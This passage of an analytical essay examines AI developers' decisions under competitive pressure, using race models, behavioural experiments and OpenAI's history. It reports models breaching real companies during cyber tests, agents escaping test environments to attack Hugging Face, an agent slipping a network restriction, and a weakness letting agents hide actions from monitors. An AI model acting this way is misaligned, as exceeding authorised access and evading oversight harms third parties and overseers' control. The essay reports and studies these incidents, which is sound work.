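Starbuck and Milliken's idea that people get used to success fits this case somewhat better than normalization of deviance does. At NASA, people saw the damage and decided to accept it, but there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic or Google knowingly accepted a breach. Anthropic began its cyber tests in February 2025 with a much less capable model and a set of 40 challenges. It has since acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk, and that stronger models require stricter controls. Basic checks may have been adequate at first and become inadequate as the models improved. But haste could also explain the lapse, as could a misunderstanding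 with Irregular, which Anthropic itself cites.

### How the developers interpreted the breaches

Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, so the models had some reason to think that the real systems were part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. An older one, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and continued anyway.

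Anthropic was cautiously encouraged by the newest model's behaviour, but noted that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a fault in the test environment can't explain every incident, and sealing the environment properly would address only part of the problem.

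Google did not regard its model's breaches as misalignment, because the model stopped after identifying the systems it had entered as real. Google also saw no need to make the breaches public, because they had done no damage. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which outsiders look for security flaws and report them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. But unlike companies that offer bug bounties, the breached companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws.

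Google reasoned like the participants in the near-miss experiments who saw a disaster that did not occur. Yet it informed the three companies and the authorities, and worked with Irregular to change the tests, so it did learn something. It may have kept silent publicly more to protect its reputation than because it misjudged the danger. That silence also harms other developers, who might check their own systems if they knew. Anthropic's review shows how quickly a rival's disclosure can lead to such a check.

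The mild outcomes are weak evidence that future breaches will be mild. Anthropic and Google together had seven incidents, none of them a disaster. Even if the incidents were independent and alike, this record would be compatible at 95% confidence with a 35% chance of disaster in each. But all seven came from tests involving the same firm, so they provide less evidence than seven independent cases would.

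### Visible incidents as a reason to slow down

AI leaders may also have seen the breaches as disasters that had almost happened and become more cautious. Business Standard points out that earlier arguments about catastrophic risk often concerned hypothetical systems, whereas these incidents involved existing models and real victims. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

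Some observers became more willing to support a halt. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation was so dangerous that a single developer should stop even if the others did not. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was not ready to agree but was much less sure he disagreed than two weeks earlier. He also reproduced a letter in which the US senator Bernie Sanders cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and asked the three companies to pause development. But the main cause of alarm was the attack on Hugging Face, which did more visible harm than the other breaches.

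The incidents' effect on the developers' leaders is harder to isolate. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says that the series of breaches prompted Amodei to call for an industry-wide slowdown. The timing is consistent with that claim, since his call came about six weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. However, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors. He might have called for a slowdown for that reason even without the breaches.

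In an essay in July, before Google's breaches became public, Hassabis proposed a body that would test frontier models and possibly coordinate a slowdown. If he wrote it before Irregular informed Google of the breaches in late July, they cannot have prompted it. To show that the breaches changed leaders' minds, one would need evidence that the leaders favoured slowing down more strongly after learning of them, and that they then made sacrifices they had previously refused to make.

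## Racing and rivalry: how competitors change the decision

An executive who takes a near miss seriously may still carry on because she expects her competitors to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it is very hard to make such an agreement enforceable. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard.

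Competition can make continuing the rational choice for each company even if all of them would be better off stopping. It can also distort people's judgement, so they keep competing after it stops being worthwhile.

### A race to build AI first

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race called *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum.
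2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s.
3. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for that team as a disaster.

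Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the follower could win by cutting its own safety far enough. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is only 0.5, the follower would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win dangerously. The leader can then choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

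Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous. With a maximum capability of 1 and e at 1, the average chance of disaster in equilibrium (where no team could do better by changing only its own choice) is:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
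|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Teams that can't see where they stand gain only a little from each small cut in safety, so they keep some precautions. When they can see that the race is close, a small cut can decide it, so the leader has to give up nearly all its safety. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but in this model close races are common enough to outweigh that extra care.

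The teams in this model choose once and can't stop. A real developer can slow down, see what its rivals do and speed up again. Two of the models published in 2026 allow for some of this.

### More companies, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

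When enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. The winner gains 10 if there is no disaster, but there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which both firms lose 30. The winner therefore expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. A firm that drops out while its rival carries on still faces the disaster, so it expects −0.4 × 30 = −12. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 12 = −9. So it stays in, although both firms would get 0 if neither built AGI.

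In this example, dropping out does not make the rival any slower or safer, but it could be the better choice if it did. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to developing more slowly and safely should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A company may also have a self-interested reason to call for regulation while it continues to race, because common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals.

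Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can lead to more safety work. Once there are so many firms that AGI has a negative expected value for them, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

### When a leader can afford to slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen only when the capability of the more advanced company, the leader, exceeds what safety research can handle. Pacing here means the leader moves only as fast as safety research does.

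Three other quantities matter: the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit (α), the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it (β), and the effective rate of disaster when both companies race (λ). They give three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the companies can't sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
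- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever happens is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, companies that start level each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, in units that adjust for their current profits. Both would rather pace, but a leader's decision depends on what it expects from the follower. If the follower will also pace once it catches up, the leader slows down. If the follower will race regardless, slowing down until the follower catches up earns the leader 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from continuing to race.

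The follower races until it catches up, even in the pacing equilibrium. In the model, this adds no danger because only the most advanced system can cause a disaster. The follower also has a strategic reason not to slow down, because the further behind it is, the less attractive waiting becomes for the leader.

Pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. A developer may use a model internally for months before its rivals know what the model can do. If rivals take six months to find out, and safety research advances at half of full speed, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. A rival can start racing once it finds out, but it starts three months behind.

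In the middle case, pacing therefore works only if the lag is short enough. If the disaster rate is constant and the other figures stay as in the example, the longest lag at which pacing still works is about three times as long when the disaster rate is 0.9 as when it is 0.7. This is because a more dangerous race gives companies more reason to keep to a slow pace, even when a rival might cheat.

### Stopping when the rival might not

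In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent. A company compares how fast further development would raise its profit with how fast it would increase the risk of disaster. If another month would raise its profit by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, it continues. Once the chance of disaster is higher than the percentage gain in profit, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

Each company is then willing to stop but needs to know that the other will too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both might race until a disaster happens.

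They then suppose that each company suspects its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. If we read their unit of time as a year, racing in their example leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each company. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 years, and stopping while the rival keeps racing forever is worth about 0.7 years.

Because companies have so much to gain from stopping together, a little trust that a rival would follow is enough to justify stopping first. If it takes a year on average to notice that a rival has stopped, stopping first is the better choice as long as there is at least an 11% chance that the rival would follow. If the annual rate of disaster is 0.6 instead of 1, the required chance rises to about 25%, because racing is less dangerous. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, rightly takes the paper's key conclusion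 to be that avoiding disaster depends on being able to trust other firms, but the amount of trust needed depends on how dangerous the companies believe the race to be.

Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance the other would be willing to stop. If it takes more than about 2.3 years to detect that the other has stopped, they can stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep going until it has proof, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, one company can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow quickly.

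Both papers assume that a disaster costs a company only its future profits. In the first section's example, the company bore only a tenth of the total loss. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that developers will stop racing only if they have to bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much liability that would take. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that the threat to a company's own profits is sometimes enough to make it stop.

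The models differ in what they predict for companies in different positions:

| Model | A company in the lead | A company behind |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Is as careful as its lead allows | Would cut safety if that let it win |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Puts more into speed as the number of rivals grows | The same, since the model concerns the number of firms and not their positions |
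| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Slows down if the danger is high enough and it expects the follower to pace too | Races until it catches up |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Stops once the risk outweighs the gain, if it trusts its rival to stop | May have stopped first and accepted a smaller share of the market |

None of these predictions involves a bias. A company that continues in one of these races may understand the danger perfectly well.

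### The dollar auction

A competition can also trap people through a series of steps that each look sensible. In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a one-dollar bill in which the highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay her bid and gets nothing.

Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob bids a dollar. Ann loses 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins. Bob then faces the same problem, since he loses a dollar if he stops but only 10 cents if he wins at $1.10. If the bidding ends at $2.95 and $3.00, they pay $5.95 between them for one dollar. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not unusual.

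Ann isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Her first 95 cents is gone whether she raises or stops, so she compares an extra 10 cents with the chance of winning a dollar. Raising is worthwhile if the chance that Bob gives up is more than 10%. Her mistake may have been to join the auction, or to keep assuming that Bob is about to quit even though he has shown several times that he isn't.

The auction need not escalate if the bidders know each other's limits. In 1986, Barry O'Neill, a researcher who applied game theory to international conflict, worked out what perfectly rational bidders would do. If two bidders each have $2.50 and raise in steps of 5 cents, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should drop out. If challenged, the first bidder would be willing to raise from 60 cents to $1.55, and then to $2.50. The second bidder can foresee this and cannot profit by bidding.

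Spending on AI resembles the dollar auction in that companies pay for training whether or not their models come first. But a company that comes second can still sell its model to customers who want a lower price or a second supplier, and use the same chips for its next model. An AI company therefore loses less by stopping than Ann does, unless customers and investors abandon everyone except the leader.

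### Competitive arousal and rivalry

In a 2005 paper, Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied why people bid more than they meant to in live and online auctions, including charity sales of decorated fibreglass cows. They proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience can excite bidders so much that they make worse decisions, and they called this excitement competitive arousal.

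Their auction records, surveys and a laboratory experiment supported this idea, but escalation of commitment also explained part of the overbidding. Some people may also have been happy to overpay because the auction was for charity. Arousal explains some decisions at AI companies better than others. It could lead an executive to bring forward a launch on the day a competitor announces one. It is a less plausible explanation for a training run that hundreds of people have planned for months, unless the competition keeps them excited the whole time.

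Rivalry can last much longer than that. In 2010, Gavin Kilduff, Hillary Elfenbein and Barry Staw published a study of American college basketball. Staw had designed the original escalation experiment. In the study, teams felt more rivalry towards opponents that were similar to them, were based nearby and had often played them in close games. Later research by Kilduff and other colleagues found that professional American football teams took more risks against their rivals, such as trying to keep the ball on fourth down instead of kicking it away.

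The heads of the leading AI companies meet several of these conditions. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI together, Amodei worked there before founding Anthropic, and their companies have competed closely for years. But nobody has measured how much rivalry affects their decisions. If rivalry matters, a company should react more strongly to a launch by an old rival than to one by an equally strong company it has no history with, whereas the race models predict the same reaction to both.

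### An experiment with two competitors

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed is rewarding but risky. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, whom they recruited online. Each played a company in a race against one other participant:

1. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's current choice.
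2. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Afterwards, both saw what the other had chosen and how far each had got.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end, which gives an average of nine rounds.
4. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If they were level, each got 50.

They also earned points in every round:

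| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them everything they had earned in the race. A player's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance.

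These rules make some Unsafe choices very profitable. Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59. If she chooses Unsafe just once, she wins by half a step and expects to earn about 103, allowing for a 6.7% chance of a setback. If she chooses Unsafe every time, she expects to earn only about 49. A player who chose Unsafe fairly often was therefore not necessarily being reckless or reacting emotionally to the competition.

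Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of later rounds. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict her behaviour in the race, but it did not.

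After seeing the first results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members chose Unsafe in 64% of later rounds, significantly more than the other groups. So players responded to the level of risk, but the drop from 64% to 56% is small for a sixfold increase in the maximum risk.

The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that players tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if her rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

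### Does a lead make people more careful?

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that being ahead reduced Unsafe choices and falling behind increased them. Their detailed results support this only for some players. The effect of a lead depended on what the two players had done in the previous round, and their fullest analysis gives these estimates:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
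|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Safe tended to be more cautious when they were ahead, especially if their rivals had also chosen Safe, while those who had just chosen Unsafe tended to be slightly less cautious when ahead. The difference between the first and third rows is statistically significant (p = 0.011). A simpler analysis that ignored these previous choices found no restraining effect of a lead.

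This could mean that people who gain a lead by taking risks come to see risk-taking as the way to keep it, which would resemble the persistence after success seen in the phone-company experiment. But Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so people inclined to choose Unsafe are more likely to be ahead. They might keep choosing it because of that inclination rather than because of their lead.

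The evidence also depends on the method of analysis. In the preregistered statistical model, the effect of the rival's last choice just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and so did the interaction between a player's lead and her own last choice (p = 0.083). The results justify another experiment, but they don't establish that a lead makes risk-takers bolder.

The players' situation also differed from that of AI companies. A player who was hopelessly behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, because setbacks only affected winners. But a trailing AI company has revenue and a reputation to lose, and an accident could harm people outside the race. The players also knew the exact odds and could see every choice their rival had made, while companies have to guess at both.

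The experiment's main limitation is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group of people developing the technology alone, it can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. It better supports the narrower claim that people tend to take risks when they can see a competitor doing so. Pairs of strangers playing for a few pounds did this without pressure from investors, employees or a public feud, so the tendency may be stronger in companies, though lawyers, boards and safety teams might restrain it.

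### "If we stop, someone less careful will lead"

Developers who worry about AI often defend continuing by saying that others would build it anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises this as the claim that if we don't build it, then they will. For a company that considers itself careful, the argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals would reach the same capabilities about as soon without us.
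2. Those rivals are less careful than we are.
3. Our being in the lead makes the outcome safer.
4. Our continuing doesn't speed the rivals up.

RogerDearnaley's guesses from the first section put the chance of disaster at about 20% if the careful company leads and 40% if a rival does. If the company continues and has an even chance of staying ahead, the overall chance is 30%, so continuing is better for everyone than stopping, which would leave the chance at 40%. But if continuing speeds up the whole race and adds 12 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the chance rises to 42%, and stopping would have been better. A small change in the fourth premise can reverse the conclusion even when the other three are true.

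The small gaps between the leading American developers support the first premise. If one of them stopped, others could probably match its latest model within months. But they wouldn't necessarily continue. Hassabis's answer in January suggests that at least one rival might stop if the others did, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models one company's restraint can lead to another's. Defenders of continuing can reply that no company has to keep a public promise, and that one rival refusing to stop is enough to make the premise true.

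Even an unbiased company can overrate itself against its rivals, like the student after the easy quiz, and this weakens the second premise. If five developers each believe that they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. One could still be right, and it would be a mistake for that company to stop merely because the others make the same claim. To support its claim, it would need evidence that outsiders can check, such as results on the same safety tests or a record of holding back models that its rivals would have released.

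Whether the third premise holds depends on what a company does with its lead. It could spend the extra months on testing, share its safety methods, or use its best model to find security flaws before someone with a similar model exploits them. If it spends every month of its lead on staying ahead, the lead makes nobody safer. If a careless rival builds an equally dangerous system six months later, the careful company has only delayed the disaster, unless it has found a way to protect against that system by then.

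This creates a tension with the first premise. The closer the rivals are, the stronger the case that stopping would achieve nothing, but the less time the leader has to be careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with enmity at its maximum, a leader who is 0.05 ahead is limited to a safety level of 0.05. A company can't consistently claim that its competitors are right behind it and that it has plenty of time for safety. It could argue that even a few weeks would help, but then it should be able to say how it would use them.

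A company can speed up its rivals in several ways, which is the main objection to the fourth premise. Competitors learn from a successful model what is possible, and investors become more willing to fund them. Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment became more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that a credible commitment to slow down would have the opposite effect. But a rival already going as fast as it can won't go any faster. The premise is therefore more plausible for a company that joins late, behind several others, than for one whose releases the rest of the industry tries to match.

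### The argument about China

Many people make the same argument about countries. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a 2025 American Enterprise Institute article that said a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". On this view, an American slowdown would only change which country gets the most powerful AI first.

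Competition with China is a better argument against a national slowdown than against a pause by one company. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of, or at least competing with, the Chinese developers. A company that cites China as its reason for continuing has to explain why the other American companies would not be enough.

Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* objects that China may be able to copy or steal American breakthroughs. If so, racing ahead gives the United States only a short advantage, and each new American model helps Chinese developers catch up. An American slowdown would then also slow China, at least partly. The reply is that copying takes time and that Chinese companies also do their own research. How much they depend on American progress is an empirical question, and the answer affects the first and fourth premises.

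China might also have its own reasons to slow down. *The Selfish Moratorium*, drawing on a game-theoretic paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that under some conditions a moratorium on superintelligence serves a country's own interests better than racing. This can be true if a government thinks a disaster would harm it wherever it started and doubts that winning would be worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models may also apply to the United States and China. If so, much depends on how quickly each country could tell that the other had stopped. Secret government projects could be harder to observe than companies that sell AI models to the public.

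## OpenAI: decisions from 2019 to 2026

Before OpenAI had anything to sell, it addressed the argument that someone less careful will build AI anyway. In its charter of April 2018, it promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly describing the company's aim as making sure that AGI goes well rather than being the one to build it.

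The promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it requires less of the company as the company becomes more successful. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. By September 2026 its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and Anthropic was among its closest competitors. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, which would mean admitting that Anthropic was both ahead and careful enough to qualify.

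The company's business changed far more than its charter did. The revenue figures here are press estimates of annualised revenue:

| When | Decision or event | OpenAI's business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Releases GPT-2 in stages | No commercial product; $1 billion from Microsoft in July |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | Tests GPT-4 before release | ChatGPT becomes a worldwide success halfway through |
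| November 2023 | Board dismisses Altman, who returns | Revenue of about $1.3 billion; a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion |
| May 2024 | Leading safety researchers resign | Revenue of about $3.4 billion |
| April 2025 | Allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system | A funding round at $300 billion |
| November 2026 | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and proposes shared limits | A funding round in progress at $1.25 trillion |

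The last valuation comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI had put off its stock-market listing until the following year.

### GPT-2: holding back a model in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the largest for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

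The lack of visible misuse in those months was only modest evidence that the model was harmless. Suppose OpenAI had thought GPT-2 was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous model would have led to visible misuse of the smaller versions 40% of the time. Seeing no misuse should then have lowered its estimate of the probability that GPT-2 was dangerous from 50% to about 38%. The slow release may also have prevented some misuse by giving others time to prepare.

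OpenAI had withheld the full-size GPT-2, but two graduate students published their own copy in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. The argument that others would build it anyway was largely correct for a text generator that a small team could copy.

OpenAI went on to treat release as a way to learn about safety. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and OpenAI decided the best way to reach a safe future was to put the technology in many people's hands, so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. This works for flaws that customers can find without much harm, but it is less useful when a model can do damage before any customer has used it, as happened in 2026.

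### ChatGPT and the months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months it tested and adjusted the model, with help from outside experts. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model and gained about a million users in five days.

OpenAI waited until March 2023 to release GPT-4. If success had made the company reckless, it might have rushed the model out more than three months earlier, in December 2022, so the wait counts against the simplest version of the house-money effect. But the wait was only partial, because Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February 2023.

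Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between developers, according to the technical document it published with the model. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect. This gave OpenAI reason to think that its own progress affected its rivals' pace, but it released the model without the extra wait.

### The board crisis and the safety departures

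On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned and most of the board was gone.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that trust between him and the board had broken down, and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for the review and published only a summary, but the directors did not mention safety in their public explanation either. People nevertheless often describe the dismissal as an attempt by cautious directors to slow the company down.

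The crisis matters for later decisions because it showed how little a formal power may achieve in practice. The board could legally remove the chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and many of them were about to sell shares. As at the Shoreham nuclear plant, careers and finances had come to depend on the organisation continuing. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a poorly explained dismissal could also account for the revolt, so a board that halted a profitable model for clear safety reasons might get more support.

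In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team studying how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned. Axios quoted Leike as writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that empirical understanding could help guide what to do next. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to mean that the best time to test safety is while developing a product. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion after GPT-2.

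Leike's complaint is what one would expect from a company that pays most attention to the results where it is doing well, or from one that understood the risk and preferred the revenue. Either way, OpenAI lost people who had been questioning its strategy. In the phone-company experiment, successful participants similarly got less of their information from executives who had doubted them.

### The 2025 clause about rivals

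In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

There is a reasonable case for this clause. If attackers can already get what they want from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI alone prevent little harm and drive away customers. But if every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them. The requirement to check the overall risk is meant to prevent that, though OpenAI does the checking itself.

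The company also made a stricter promise that year that if a model's abilities reached the "Critical" level, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted that promise in his August 2026 letter to Altman, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, and argued that the time to halt had come.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities, compromised accounts elsewhere and gained access to Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. While investigating the attack, OpenAI found that for months, models in training had been able to access what was in effect a shared message board. The company's earlier record had looked clean partly because this had gone unnoticed. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations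 about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold that day. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. OpenAI slowed down without its closest rival, Anthropic, which saw no need to pause at the time, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

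### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

While these pauses were in force, OpenAI had a finished model, Astra, to sell. In early August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it locked the model down. Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the precautions but noted that Altman still meant to release Astra soon. OpenAI began the release on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the attack.

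Whether this broke the 2025 promise depends on whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI justified the release by citing the protections it had built, including limits on who could use the most dangerous abilities, and did not rely on the clause about rivals. Sanders wanted a general pause, but the promise required a halt only until strong safeguards were in place, and OpenAI judged whether they were strong enough.

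The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mixed. In OpenAI's test, described in the first section, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems to avoid doing its task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that these attacks were simulated. Both results can be right because the tests covered different behaviour. The institute's finding became public after the release, and it is unclear when OpenAI learned of it.

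OpenAI paused its $200-a-month Pro subscriptions to manage demand for Astra, Business Today reported. Three days after the model's release, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. The demand gave OpenAI a commercial reason to go faster in the same week that its chief scientist argued for slowing down.

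### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing top-priority alerts already applied, its staff exceeded it by about two hours.

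OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with access to tools. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced the restart on 23 October.

Before restarting, OpenAI tested its research environments by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This was a serious test because the environments could fail it, and at first they did. The repairs are harder to judge from outside. In an earlier review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found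 further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

The pauses stopped much less than the word suggests. The list of releases on OpenAI's website shows that the company kept launching products throughout the autumn:

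| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October to 17 November | A new version of Astra | GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users; GPT-6.1 Terra |

Pausing training while continuing to sell finished models is consistent if the danger lies in the training. The revenue from those sales made the pause cheaper.

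### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

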